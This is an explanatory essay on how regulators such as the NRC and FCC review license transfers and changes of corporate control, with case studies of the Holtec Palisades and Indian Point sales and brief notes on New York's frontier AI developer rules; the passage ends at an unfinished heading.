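# Regulator Approval of License Transfers and Changes in Control, and What an AI Equivalent Would Need

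## What happens to a company's obligations when its owner changes

When a business is sold, the buyer and seller must settle which of its obligations the buyer will bear. In most American industries they decide this themselves, within the limits of contract and corporate law. Antitrust authorities may review a large deal's effect on competition, but usually no government body reviews whether the buyer is fit to run the business. In nuclear power, radio and banking, by contrast, a company needs a license, which is government permission to do something otherwise unlawful, and with few exceptions a regulator can review a new owner before the deal closes.

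A company's obligations can come from a statute, a contract with someone who can sue, or its own public commitments, such as a safety policy or privacy notice, which it can usually rewrite. A sale affects these three kinds of obligation very differently, and the effect depends a good deal on the legal form the parties choose for the sale.

### Shares, mergers and assets

Egan, Tafe and Thompson (2002), in *Asset Acquisitions*, sort deals into purchases of shares, purchases of assets, and statutory combinations such as mergers.

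In a share purchase, the buyer pays the shareholders for their shares, and the company becomes the buyer's subsidiary. The company remains the same legal person, with the same factories, debts and statutory duties. Bab and Tartakovskiy (2016), in *Basic Transaction Structures in Health Care M&A*, point out that it also keeps liabilities nobody has yet disclosed. Most of its contracts continue too. A clause that forbids the company to assign a contract (transfer it to someone else) generally has no effect on a share sale, because the company has not transferred the contract. Some contracts therefore require consent to a change in control, which is a change in who has the power to direct the company's management or policies. The new owner gains the power to choose the board, and the board can withdraw any policy that no law or contract obliges it to keep.

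A company without shares can change hands in much the same way. A buyer typically acquires a nonprofit hospital, for example, by taking over the power to appoint and remove its directors. When Bab and Tartakovskiy wrote, about 73% of American community hospitals outside state and local government were nonprofits.

A merger combines two companies into one. Under the Delaware Code's *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations following merger* (2025), all debts, liabilities and duties of the merging companies attach to the survivor, and others can enforce them as if the survivor had incurred them. Which company survives matters for contracts. In a "reverse triangular" merger, the buyer sets up a subsidiary and merges it into the target, which survives, so the result resembles a share purchase. In a "forward triangular" merger, the target merges into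 the subsidiary and ceases to exist, so its contracts pass to a different legal person and clauses against assignment can apply.

In an asset purchase, by contrast, the buyer takes only the assets and liabilities that the agreement lists, and the rest stay with the seller. Siviglia (2020) warns in *Acquisitions* that this is a much more complicated transaction. One reason is that the buyer may need other parties' consent, and Egan and colleagues observe that a landlord or business partner can demand concessions in return. The buyer may also need to have permits transferred or, where the law doesn't allow that, apply for new ones, with hearings, delay and some risk of losing the permission. A buyer can also lose exemptions that the seller had only because its business was older than the rules.

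The law overrides the agreement in some cases. The law firm Freshfields counts four traditional exceptions that most states recognize. One covers a buyer whose conduct implies that it took on a liability, even if the agreement disclaims it. Another is the "de facto merger", an asset sale that courts treat as a merger, for instance because the seller's shareholders became shareholders of the buyer. Egan and colleagues add that a buyer can inherit liability for unpaid state taxes, contaminated land, defective products, pensions and unfair labor practices, each in some states or under some statutes. Most of these exceptions protect people the seller already owed or had harmed. They offer little to someone who wants the buyer to keep running the business the way the seller said it would. Statutes about conduct do bind the buyer because it now carries on the regulated activity, but they require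 only what their terms cover.

Egan and colleagues write that buyers generally do better with an asset purchase and sellers with a share sale or merger. The two sides bargain over the deal's structure because of taxes and old liabilities, but the structure they choose can also determine whether a safety duty survives, even if neither side considered it.

### Published promises

A company's published policy binds a new owner less than the company's other obligations do. After a share purchase, the policy lasts until the new board changes it, and after an asset purchase, the buyer can say it never made the promise.

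Privacy is a partial exception. When Facebook proposed to buy the messaging company WhatsApp in 2014, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote to both companies that WhatsApp had to keep its privacy promises. If it didn't, both companies could violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which the agency uses against deceptive and unfair business practices. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, the agency's chairman, Ferguson (2025), similarly told the government lawyers overseeing the case that the company's privacy promises would apply to any sale of its users' data, and that a buyer should expressly agree to be bound by them.

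Both letters state an agency's position and are not court rulings. The facts were also unusually favorable to that position. Users had handed over their data relying on the promises, and 23andMe's privacy statement provided that it would continue to apply under a new owner. Even then, the 2014 letter required users' consent only for material changes in the use of data that WhatsApp already held. For data collected later, it recommended letting users opt out. A promise about how a firm will test its next product involves no data that users have already handed over, so it is harder to argue that anyone relied on it.

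A legislature can make a company's self-written promise enforceable. From January 1, 2027, the New York General Business Law's *Transparency requirements* will oblige large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Under the same law's *Violations*, a developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. But the developer may rewrite the framework without anyone's consent, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within thirty days. A new owner would inherit an enforceable promise but could replace it in the first week, as long as the new version still covered the topics the statute lists.

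### What a license adds

The U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a license broadly, as any agency permit, certificate, registration, charter or other form of permission, and includes in "licensing" the power to attach conditions to a license, modify it or revoke it. In a sale, the buyer needs this permission, so the regulator can refuse the buyer or consent on terms.

Without a review when a licensed company changes owners, a buyer could avoid the test for getting a license. *Notice of Acquisition of Control* (2019), a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation staff manual, describes investors who bought "stripped charters", insured banks with no real business left in them, instead of applying for a new charter and deposit insurance. Congress strengthened the review in 2006 partly because of this practice. For nuclear reactors, *Transfer of licenses* in the Code of Federal Regulations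 requires an application to transfer an operating license to include as much information about the new holder's identity and its technical and financial qualifications as a first application would.

A license can change hands directly or indirectly. In a direct transfer, the license or the licensed facility passes from one legal person to another, as in an asset sale. In an indirect transfer, the licensee (the legal person that holds the license and is responsible for its duties) stays the same but comes under new control, for example through a new parent company. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio use, calls the first an assignment and the second a transfer of control in a fact sheet for businesses with private radio licenses (FCC 2000). It requires prior consent to both, even when a subsidiary merges into its own parent. If the rule covered only one form, the parties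 could avoid the consent requirement by using the other.

Which obligations pass to the new owner with the license depends on whether they are conditions or commitments. A condition is a duty that the regulator writes into a license or an approval order and can enforce. A commitment is a promise by the company, which the regulator can enforce only if a law, an order or an agreement allows it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2013), makes this distinction in an instruction to its reactor staff. A licensee generally needs the NRC's approval to change a condition, but it can change or drop a commitment through its own procedures. The NRC still expects licensees to honor commitments in good faith and audits a sample of them every three years. Staff may not base a safety approval on a commitment unless they turn it into a binding obligation or write it into one of the plant's mandatory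 safety documents. In 2011, the agency's inspector general found that staff did not understand the term "commitment" consistently and may have accepted commitments where they needed binding requirements.

### The working parts of a review

Such a regime needs an event that triggers the review, a test for the acquirer, conditions that carry over or that the regulator adds, and a sanction for going ahead without consent.

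The definition of a change in control determines which transactions need approval. The nuclear rule covers transfers made "voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly", so it applies to forced sales as well as negotiated ones. Bank regulators use numerical thresholds. The FDIC defines control as the power to direct a bank's management or policies, or to vote 25 percent of any class of its voting shares, and in some circumstances it presumes control from 10 percent. The FCC also looks for de facto control, which is actual power over a company's decisions regardless of share ownership. One example it gives is a general partner who owns less than half of a partnership but controls it under the partnership agreement.

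Some regulators apply broader tests than others when deciding whether to approve a transfer. The NRC asks whether the new holder is qualified and whether the transfer is otherwise consistent with the law. The FCC has far more discretion because it must find that the transfer serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity".

A regulator can attach conditions to a transfer to address a concern about a particular buyer. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers* describes the 1999 transfer of a reactor at Three Mile Island to AmerGen, a company half owned by British Energy. Federal law bars foreign control of a reactor licensee, so the NRC required a plan that kept safety decisions under the control of AmerGen's American co-owner and had US citizens make them.

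In 2000, the FCC's base fine for an unauthorized transfer was $8,000 if real control changed and $1,000 if only the form of ownership did, though the agency could adjust either figure. A large buyer might treat these fines as a cost of the deal. Bank law has a heavier remedy in some cases. For example, a person who inherits a controlling stake may notify the FDIC afterwards, but must give up control if the agency disapproves.

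### Approval, non-objection and notice

Regimes also differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under an approval regime, such as the NRC's or the FCC's, the deal cannot legally close until the regulator consents. The FCC's fact sheet warns licensees that filing an application is not enough and that they must wait for the agency to grant it.

Under a non-objection regime, the deal may close after a waiting period unless the regulator objects. For example, a bank's acquirer must give the FDIC at least 60 days' written notice. The FDIC can extend its review by 30 days at its discretion, and then twice more by up to 45 days each for reasons listed in the statute, for a maximum of 180 days from the date it accepts the notice as substantially complete. If the FDIC has not objected by the end of the review period, the deal is approved automatically. An agency too overstretched to act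 in time therefore lets the deal through, whereas its delay would hold the deal up if the law required explicit approval.

A notice regime requires the company to tell the regulator about a deal but gives the regulator no power to stop it. The New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), also effective on January 1, 2027, is an example from AI, where no US statute licenses frontier developers. A large developer must file a statement that identifies its main owners, and renew it whenever a frontier model changes owners. Failure to file can cost $1,000 a day. The filing is somewhat like a license, because a large developer must keep it current to operate in the state, but the section sets no test for a new owner to pass.

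### One firm, sold two ways

Suppose a firm called Calder uses a radiation source to sterilize surgical instruments. It cannot transfer its license, directly or indirectly, without the regulator's consent. The license requires Calder to have an independent engineer inspect the source every quarter. A contract with a hospital requires Calder to return the hospital's instruments within two days and bars it from assigning the contract without the hospital's consent. Calder also promises on its website to shut the source down after any fault and publish an account of what went wrong. No regulator or customer asked for that promise.

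A company called Orme buys all of Calder's shares. This is an indirect transfer, so the regulator reviews Orme. If the regulator consents, Calder still holds the license and the engineer keeps coming. The hospital has no say, because Calder has assigned nothing and the contract has no clause on changes in control. The promise on the website stands until Orme's new directors take it down, which they can do the day the sale closes.

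Suppose Orme buys the source, the building and the hospital contract instead. The license has to pass to Orme, which makes this a direct transfer. The regulator can refuse consent, or it can give consent, keep the inspection condition and add others. The hospital must agree before Orme takes over the contract, and may ask for better terms. The website promise stays with Calder, which no longer has a source to shut down.

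In either sale, the promise binds Orme only if it becomes a binding term before closing. The regulator could make it a condition of its consent or, in the asset sale, the hospital could make it a term of the contract. A regulator may well not look for such a promise. According to the NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers*, plant personnel, procedures and policies are typically not part of a transfer, and the staff's review is largely about whether the new licensee meets the agency's requirements on finances and decommissioning funds. If Calder's regulator had granted the original license partly because of the website promise but had never written the promise into the license, it would have no condition to enforce against Orme.

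## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves new owners of nuclear plants

The NRC's power over the sale of nuclear plants comes from section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ("Inalienability of Licenses"). The NRC commissioners' *Memorandum and Order* on the sale of a Michigan plant restates the rule that nobody may transfer a license granted under the Act without the NRC's written consent. For reactors, section 50.80 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations extends the rule to "any right thereunder", so a company needs consent to take over even part of what a license permits, such as a minority share in a plant or the authority to operate a plant that someone else owns. The regulation also covers construction permits, so the sale of an unfinished plant requires review too.

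Some corporate changes are too small to need consent. The NRC's *Procedures for Handling License Transfers* (2017), an instruction to its reactor staff, requires a review for mergers and new holding companies, but not for a change of company name or a simple internal reorganization.

The NRC reviewed more than 115 license transfer applications between 1999 and January 2020, a total that does not separate approvals from refusals. Direct transfers were less common than indirect ones, most of which followed mergers or acquisitions high up in a corporate group. In April and May 2026, the NRC (2026) published transfer orders for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, the Palo Verde plant in Arizona and a medical isotope facility owned by SHINE Technologies.

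### Who applies and what the NRC must find

The acquirer must give the same information about its identity and qualifications as an applicant for an initial license. It must also explain the purpose of the transfer and the transaction behind it, and agree to limit access to Restricted Data, a category of classified nuclear information. The NRC can ask for more information, for example about safeguards against radioactive hazards.

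The existing licensee usually files the application, but a buyer or co-owner can too. If one of them does, the NRC may require either the licensee's written consent or a court order showing that the applicant has a right to possess the plant. The court order option allows for involuntary transfers, in which the licensee may refuse to cooperate. At the Wolf Creek plant, two co-owners applied over the objection of a third. NRC staff consider hostile takeovers possible but extremely rare, and they must notify the current licensee in such a case.

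Under the regulation, the NRC "will approve" the application if it finds the buyer qualified and the transfer otherwise lawful. That wording leaves the NRC little room to refuse a qualified buyer because another owner might be better or because the buyer's business strategy looks unwise.

When the NRC staff review a licensee's qualifications in an indirect transfer, they ask only whether the change in control would affect those qualifications, because the licensee stays the same and the NRC has already found it qualified.

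### From application to closing

A project manager at the NRC runs each review and works with the agency's lawyers from the start. They first check whether the applicant has correctly described the deal as direct or indirect, since this determines which documents the NRC must issue. After an initial check that the application is complete, the agency publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Anyone may comment within 30 days, but a person who wants a hearing must request one within 20 days.

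The staff then write a ten-section safety evaluation, much of it about finances. A financial analyst writes five sections, on financial qualifications, decommissioning funds, antitrust, foreign control and insurance. A technical reviewer writes one, and the project manager writes the other four, including a short finding that the transfer needs no environmental assessment because NRC rules exempt license transfers as a category.

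If the staff are satisfied, the NRC consents by issuing an order. The order must include every condition in the safety evaluation, and the project manager is responsible for checking that it does. For an indirect transfer, the staff's work generally ends with the order and the evaluation. A direct transfer also requires a license amendment, because the license has to name its new holder. The NRC attaches the amendment to the order unsigned and undated, then signs it on the day the parties close. The staff call this a conforming amendment because it only makes the license conform to the new ownership.

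NRC consent may not be enough to close a deal. State utility commissions and other federal agencies have their own powers over rates, competition and public benefit, and the parties must wait for every approval that applies. The NRC's consent can also expire. *In the Matter of STP Nuclear Operating Company* (2023), an NRC order about a Texas plant, gave the parties one year to close, with an extension only for good cause.

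Lawyers for the buyer and seller plan these deals months ahead, and according to the instruction, all parties can incur large financial penalties if the review runs past the planned closing date. Project managers therefore agree on a timetable with the applicant and try to keep to it. This seems a reasonable courtesy in a routine merger, but it means that the staff follow a schedule built around the deal, while opponents have to meet the deadlines in the hearing rules.

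### Hearings that can outlast the sale

The hearing rules date from 1998 and appear in the eCFR's *Procedures for Hearings on License Transfer Applications*. Written comments are the easy way to take part, but they aren't part of the record on which the Commission decides. Anyone who wants the Commission to rule on an objection has to petition for a hearing.

The commissioners ordinarily preside over the hearing themselves. They or their delegate question the witnesses, and participants may only suggest questions. Participants cannot subpoena documents or testimony. This matters most for objections about money, because applicants usually ask the NRC to withhold their financial projections from the public. An opponent who wants the withheld figures must ask the applicant for them, not the NRC.

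Under the rules, the staff should promptly approve or deny the transfer even while a hearing is pending, but they must give the commissioners five working days' notice before issuing the order. An opponent then has five days to ask the Commission to suspend the order, in a filing of up to ten pages. The Commission considers whether the opponent would suffer irreparable injury, whether it has made a strong showing that it is likely to win, how a suspension would affect other participants, and the public interest. Unless the Commission suspends an approval, the parties can close the deal.

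Companies that complete a transfer before the hearing ends do so at their own risk. The commissioners explain in their order on the Michigan sale that an application lacks the agency's final approval until the hearing ends in the applicant's favor. If the applicant loses, the Commission can rescind the transfer, modify it, or add conditions. In an earlier case, the Commission noted that it could even require the parties to return a plant to its previous owner. That would be drastic, and probably harder to do as time passes, because the seller may have dismissed its staff or left the business.

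### Money to run the plant and money to dismantle it

The financial test depends on how the acquirer earns its income. The NRC generally doesn't require further proof that an acquirer can pay for operations if the acquirer is an "electric utility", a company that recovers its costs through rates set by itself or a separate regulator. For any other acquirer, the staff examine its sources of revenue and the plant's projected operating costs over five years. If one company will own the plant and another will operate it, the staff also check the contract between them to see who pays.

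The second financial duty is decommissioning, which means taking a plant safely out of service and reducing its radioactivity until the NRC can release the site and end the license. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* for the Michigan sale describes the rules. A licensee must give reasonable assurance that it will have at least the minimum amount of money that the NRC calculates by formula. One accepted method is a trust fund that the owner pays into while the plant is running. The owner of a prepaid fund may assume that it will grow by up to 2 percent a year after inflation.

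The licensee may spend the fund only on legitimate decommissioning work, unless the NRC grants an exemption. It must leave enough in the fund to keep the reactor in safe storage if something unexpected happens. After the plant closes for good, the licensee must report on the fund by March 31 each year and provide further financial assurance if it projects a shortfall.

These duties apply to whoever holds the license, so a buyer that underestimated the work cannot use its contract with the seller to escape them. When a company buys a closed reactor, the fund can matter more to it than the plant, because the reactor no longer produces electricity to sell and the fund pays for the cleanup the company takes on.

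The acquirer must also have property insurance for the site and take part in the federal scheme that covers claims by the public after an accident. Antitrust is a minor part of the review, because the Atomic Energy Act does not require an antitrust review of a transfer once a plant has begun operating.

### Technical ability and foreign control

To assess technical ability, the staff look at how the transfer would change the organization that runs the plant. The applicant supplies charts of its corporate management, shows how the nuclear part of the business relates to the rest, and explains how the plant will have uninterrupted technical support. The depth of the review depends on how much the plant's personnel and organization will change. Technical ability is generally not an issue in an indirect transfer.

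For decades, foreign control was a much harder barrier. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC to license a reactor to any company that it knows or has reason to believe is "owned, controlled, or dominated" by foreigners. Since a 1966 decision, regulators have looked at all the circumstances to judge whether a foreign entity would have the power to direct the licensee's actions, according to *NRC Eases Foreign Ownership Restrictions, Opening US Nuclear Sector to Investment*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis. A part-foreign owner could sometimes satisfy them with a plan that kept control in American hands, as AmerGen did at Three Mile Island. But the NRC denied a license for a proposed third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, and it put significant conditions on two proposed reactors at the South Texas Project. Both cases involved new reactors, but the same ban applies to sales.

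Congress loosened the ban in July 2024 through the ADVANCE Act, and the NRC's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control or Domination* (2026) would add the change to the agency's regulations. The ban no longer applies to governments, companies and citizens of India or of countries that belonged to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, when the Act became law. Congress excluded countries under certain US sanctions on that date, and the NRC concluded that this rules out Turkey. The agency considered the change uncontroversial and planned for the regulation to take effect on July 7, 2026 unless it received significant adverse comments by May 26. The exemption comes from the Act, so it does not depend on that timetable.

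The NRC must still find that licensing the foreign owner would not be "inimical" to national defense and security or to public health and safety. It would now judge a British company like AmerGen's part-owner on its own case instead of barring it almost automatically. The old ban still applies to buyers from countries outside the exemption, such as China or Russia.

### Why duties stay with the plant

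In all of these transfers, the acquirer takes the license as it stands. A conforming amendment typically just replaces one company's name with another's. The operating limits, reporting duties and special conditions stay in place unless someone separately applies to change them. They bind the buyer even if it never separately agrees to assume them, and the seller can't exclude them from the deal. Opponents can challenge the amendment only by arguing that it doesn't accurately reflect the approved transfer.

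The NRC staff will keep working on the old owner's pending requests, such as applications for exemptions, only if the new owner files a statement under oath that it "adopts and endorses" them.

Another reason the NRC does not expect a transfer to harm public health and safety is that, according to its staff instruction, the plant's organization and staff, including senior managers, typically stay "essentially unchanged", as do its procedures and policies. But Section 50.80 does not require an acquirer to keep the managers, or any procedure that the license doesn't already protect. The NRC's reasoning is strongest when the company being sold is a holding company far up the ownership chain from a working plant, and much weaker when the purpose of the sale is to do something different with the site.

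A license also binds only the licensee, which may be a subsidiary with few assets. The parent company with the money is a separate legal person. One solution is a support agreement, in which a parent or affiliate contracts to provide funds to the licensee. Companies in the same group could ordinarily cancel such an agreement at any time, so it gives the regulator little assurance unless cancellation requires the regulator's consent.

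The NRC's 2023 order on the South Texas Project shows how this works in a sale. Constellation, a large operator of nuclear plants, was acquiring control of NRG South Texas's 44 percent share in the two reactors. NRG South Texas had two support agreements, dating from April and November 2006. The NRC found Constellation qualified and consented to the cancellation of these agreements, but only once the sale closed and control passed to Constellation, so they stayed in force until then. The duty under the agreements did not pass to Constellation, because the NRC accepted Constellation itself in place of the old support.

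Opposition did little to slow that sale. The cities of San Antonio and Austin, which owned the other 56 percent of the plant, asked the NRC to dismiss the application, suspend its review and hold a hearing. The staff approved the transfer on October 30, 2023, less than five months after the application, while those requests were still pending. The only condition was that the Commission could still rescind the approval, modify it or add conditions after any hearing or ruling on the cities' objections.

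### Entergy sells Palisades for dismantling

The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan began commercial operation in 1971. Its owner, Entergy, decided to close it by May 2022 and sell it to Holtec, a company that dismantles nuclear plants and makes equipment for storing their fuel. The companies applied for NRC consent in December 2020. The sale included Big Rock Point, a Michigan site where only stored fuel remained.

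Decommissioning Palisades would have taken 60 years under Entergy, but Holtec planned to finish in about 20. A new subsidiary, Holtec Palisades, would own the plant, and another, Holtec Decommissioning International, would have the authority to run the site. The owner promised to pay all of the operator's costs without limit, but it intended to pay them from the plant's trust fund, so the promise depended heavily on the cost estimate. The NRC staff's safety evaluation gives the figures, with costs in 2020 dollars.

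| Palisades | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Trust fund at the end of 2020 | 553.8 |
| Estimated cost of radiological decommissioning | 443.2 |
| Estimated cost of managing spent fuel | 166.1 |
| Estimated cost of restoring the site | 34.7 |
| Total estimated cost | 644.0 |
| NRC formula minimum for radiological decommissioning | 486.7 |
| Surplus the staff projected for 2041 | 27.3 |

The fund held about $90 million less than the total cost, and investment growth was supposed to make up the difference. Holtec also needed an exemption, because the rules reserve the fund for radiological decommissioning and Holtec wanted to spend about $200 million of it on other work.

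Holtec's estimate for the radiological work was about 9 percent below the minimum set by the NRC's formula. The companies argued that the formula uses generic inputs, whereas their estimate used site data and actual prices. The NRC staff accepted this argument, and also accepted a 12 percent allowance for unexpected costs in most of the estimate. Holtec defended the allowance with risk models and its experience at two other closed plants.

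The margin was still thin. The projected surplus of $27.3 million was smaller than the $43.5 million gap between Holtec's estimate and the formula minimum. If the radiological work had cost what the formula predicted, the fund would have run out at the growth rate the staff assumed. An overrun of about 4 percent on the whole project, beyond the allowance already in the estimate, would have had the same effect. But the staff assumed growth of only 2 percent a year after inflation, while shares in large American companies had returned about 7 percent a year over the previous two decades. Higher returns could have covered a considerable overrun.

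Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, petitioned for a hearing in February 2021. In *AG Nessel Files Petition with NRC* (2021), her office argued that Holtec had significantly underestimated the costs and might not have enough money for such a risky project. Nessel also questioned the request to spend the trust fund, which electricity customers had paid for, on other work.

The staff approved the transfer and granted the exemption together in December 2021, according to the American Nuclear Society (ANS, 2021). The application had named a joint venture with the engineering company SNC-Lavalin as the contractor for day-to-day work at the site. In January 2022, Holtec told the NRC that its own subsidiary would instead absorb the venture's resources and employ the workers directly. The sale closed on June 28, 2022, according to *Holtec’s PSDAR and DCE for Palisades*, a page by Beyond Nuclear,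 a campaign group that had sought a hearing.

On July 15, more than two weeks after the closing and almost 17 months after Nessel's petition, the Commission granted Michigan a hearing. It rejected the petitions from Beyond Nuclear and its allies, a regional environmental law group and one individual. The NRC (2023) later listed the four issues it had admitted. One was whether the cost estimate could reasonably fall below the formula minimum. Another was Holtec's assumption that the Department of Energy would remove all the spent fuel over 11 years, starting in 2030. The department had already broken its contract to take the fuel, and nobody knew when it would start. A later start would mean paying for more years of storage, though the owner expected to recover those costs from the government through litigation or a settlement.

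In May 2023, ExchangeMonitor's *Lower Palisades decommissioning estimate justifiable, NRC says* (2023) reported that the staff still considered the low estimate justifiable, and that their review had not addressed the state's biggest complaints.

### Holtec prepares Palisades for a restart

Later that year, Holtec began asking the NRC for permission to run Palisades again. The staff had reviewed Holtec on the premise that it would dismantle the reactor. They had not tested whether it could pay to operate one, because the license would no longer allow operation once Entergy had shut the plant and removed its fuel.

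To restart the plant, Holtec needed NRC approval for an exemption, four license amendments and another transfer, which would move operating authority from its decommissioning subsidiary to a new company called Palisades Energy. Beyond Nuclear and two other groups requested a hearing on the transfer, but the Commission denied their request in April 2025. The NRC approved the transfer on July 24 (*In the Matter of Palisades Energy, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant*, 2025). Holtec Palisades remained the owner and kept the decommissioning trust fund.

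The NRC also restored the plant's earlier safety documents. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulatory approvals pave way for Palisades restart*, these included the technical specifications, the emergency and security plans, and maintenance and inspection programs. The plant would restart under its original operating license, which the NRC said would expire in March 2031.

In September 2026 a fuel assembly tilted while Holtec was loading the reactor. Moltzen (2026), in *Holtec Postponed Its IPO*, reported that the company paused the work and would ask the NRC to approve its retrieval plan through a license amendment. Holtec had postponed an IPO that could have raised up to $900 million four days before it disclosed the problem.

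Palisades is good evidence that a license can hold an owner to the activity a regulator has reviewed, but it gives less confidence in the review of the owner's plans. The staff approved a 20-year spending program on a narrow margin, and Holtec set out to replace that program within about 18 months of closing the purchase.

### Indian Point and Holtec's 2026 reorganization

Holtec bought the Indian Point plant, in the New York suburbs, from Entergy in a similar deal. S&P Global reported that the NRC approved the transfer in November 2020 while several hearing requests were pending, again subject to its power to rescind or modify the approval later. New York State then sought court review of the Commission's 2021 order on the sale in *New York v. NRC*. Holtec says a separate decommissioning agreement, which Westchester County signed, remains in place. Such an agreement can give a local government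 its own rights, in addition to what the NRC enforces through the license.

In 2026 Holtec began to reorganize the ownership of its closed plants. It moved the Big Rock Point license from Holtec Palisades to a separate company, a direct transfer that the NRC approved (*In the Matter of Holtec Big Rock Point, LLC*, 2026). In May Holtec applied for a larger, indirect transfer covering Big Rock Point, Indian Point, Pilgrim in Massachusetts and Oyster Creek in New Jersey. An independent fiduciary manager would take control of the companies that own the sites, while control of Holtec's decommissioning subsidiary would not change.

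The NRC's project manager estimated in an email to the company that the review would take 75 hours of staff time and finish by August 31 (Doell, 2026, *Holtec Decommissioning International*). Seventy-five hours is short for a change of control at four sites, but it makes sense if the main question is whether the existing licensees remain qualified, with the same trust funds and the same company doing the work.

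Critics are more concerned about who would pay if the funds ran out. In News 12 Westchester's *Officials, advocates question Holtec’s Indian Point restructuring plan* (2026), a lawyer for the environmental group Riverkeeper said the change would limit liability for a shortfall. An affiliate called DEAMCO would become the new parent of the Indian Point companies, and the lawyer said Holtec had not shown that DEAMCO had any assets of its own. Holtec replied that nothing about the trusts would change and that the independent manager should increase oversight of the spending. The mayor of Buchanan, the village where the plant stands, said she understood the funds to be sufficient.

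By November, Holtec was saying that the NRC had "reviewed and blessed" the reorganization, but the plan still needed approval from New York's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities. Westchester's county executive, Ken Jenkins, had asked that commission to reject the plan unless it came with clear, enforceable guarantees that taxpayers and electricity customers would not have to pay for the cleanup. Katz (2026) reported in *Cortlandt supervisor supports Jenkins on rejecting Holtec’s corporate restructuring* that Jenkins repeated the request on November 16. The state commission can therefore still demand those guarantees, whatever the NRC has decided about the licensees' qualifications.

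## How the Federal Communications Commission approves new owners and attaches conditions

The FCC must make a much wider judgment than the NRC, which has to approve a qualified buyer if the transfer is otherwise lawful. Section 310(d) of the Communications Act of 1934 forbids anyone to transfer a station license, or control of the company that holds it, without applying to the FCC, which can consent only if it finds that the transfer will serve the public interest. Congress did not define that phrase, and the FCC has relied on it to consider competition, prices, local news and jobs, and to obtain promises from buyers on all of them.

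The rule covers many businesses outside broadcasting. In its fact sheet, the FCC mentions manufacturers, railroads, utilities and security companies, some of which need a license only for the radios their employees carry. The agency had recently investigated several private licensees that changed hands without its consent, and suspected that many others did not know about the rule.

The Act does limit the FCC's discretion. The agency must treat the buyer as an applicant for the license, and may not consider whether somebody else would make a better owner.

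Telephone companies and other carriers also need consent under section 214 of the Act, which requires a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" to acquire or operate a line. Under FCC rules, a simple domestic deal goes through automatically on the 31st day after public notice unless the staff intervene, so for these deals section 214 works more like a non-objection regime than an approval regime.

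### Who controls a licensee

Anyone who can vote more than half of a company's shares controls it in law. Below that level, the FCC looks for de facto control. For most licenses it applies six factors from a 1963 decision, *Intermountain Microwave*, which the FCC (2003) restated in a rule on leasing radio spectrum. It examines whether the licensee:

- has unrestricted use of the station's facilities and equipment
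- controls daily operations
- makes and carries out policy decisions, including filings with the FCC
- hires, supervises and dismisses the staff
- pays the bills
- receives the profits

The factors matter most when one company holds a license and another runs the station. This is common in local television, where ownership limits give large groups a reason to leave a license in a smaller company's name. In March 2024, the FCC accused Nexstar, the country's largest owner of local stations, of taking control of WPIX in New York without consent. Mission held the license, and Nexstar ran the station under contract. The FCC proposed fines of about $1.2 million for Nexstar and $600,000 for Mission. These were far above the $8,000 base fine in the 2000 fact sheet, but small compared with Nexstar's yearly revenue of nearly $5 billion. The FCC also told the companies to sell WPIX to an unrelated buyer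 or bring Nexstar back within the national ownership limit some other way. Losing the station would have cost Nexstar more than the fine.

By 2003, the FCC had decided that the six factors were too strict for spectrum leases. Under them, a company with unused spectrum could not simply let another company build its own equipment and use the frequencies, because the licensee would not control the equipment. For these leases only, the FCC adopted a test based on who is responsible for following the rules. The licensee keeps de facto control if it oversees the lessee's compliance and handles dealings with the FCC. It must know enough about the lessee's operations to do this, and must keep the right to inspect them and end the lease. Such a lease needs no approval. The licensee can instead transfer de facto control for the length of the lease through a faster approval procedure, and the lessee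 then becomes directly responsible to the FCC.

### When the full review applies

A change in control is "substantial" if new people gain control and "pro forma" if the same people keep it in a different legal form. For example, a change is pro forma if a sole owner incorporates the business, or puts the shares in a trust and becomes the trustee. Both kinds generally require the FCC's prior consent, although carriers that serve the public may report some pro forma changes afterwards.

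For a substantial change in a broadcaster's ownership or control, the parties file a "long form". The FCC publishes a notice and waits at least 30 days, during which opponents can petition it to deny the application. A pro forma change requires only a "short form", with no waiting period, petitions to deny or hearing. The Act also allows the simpler procedure for involuntary transfers, such as those after a licensee's death or bankruptcy, because somebody has to run the station in the meantime. A later sale to a permanent owner goes through the full review.

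In 1985, a shareholder group wanted to replace the board of Storer Communications, a broadcasting company, through a proxy contest, in which rival sides ask shareholders for their votes. The group owned or could vote 5.3 percent of the shares, and it planned to sell the company's assets and distribute the proceeds to shareholders. Storer's directors argued that electing a new board would transfer de facto control, even without a sale of the company, and therefore required the long form. The FCC's staff disagreed because they thought ultimate control would remain with the shareholders.

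The commissioners decided that the election would transfer control and needed prior consent, but that the change was not substantial because no shares or voting rights would change hands. They required a short form with extra information about the nominees' citizenship, their other media interests, and any adverse findings against them on matters such as fraud, antitrust and discrimination.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld this approach in *Storer Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1985). Shareholders often begin proxy contests only weeks before a company's annual meeting, so a long review could protect the sitting directors from any challenge. The court also noted that shareholders could later remove the new directors, and that the plan to liquidate the company would need a two-thirds vote and a full FCC review.

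This reasoning depends on shareholders still being able to overrule the board. It also leaves a gap, because a board can turn over completely in a few years without any review. The court observed that directors may retire or resign one at a time, and that the FCC required a company only to report such changes in its annual ownership report.

### How the FCC decides

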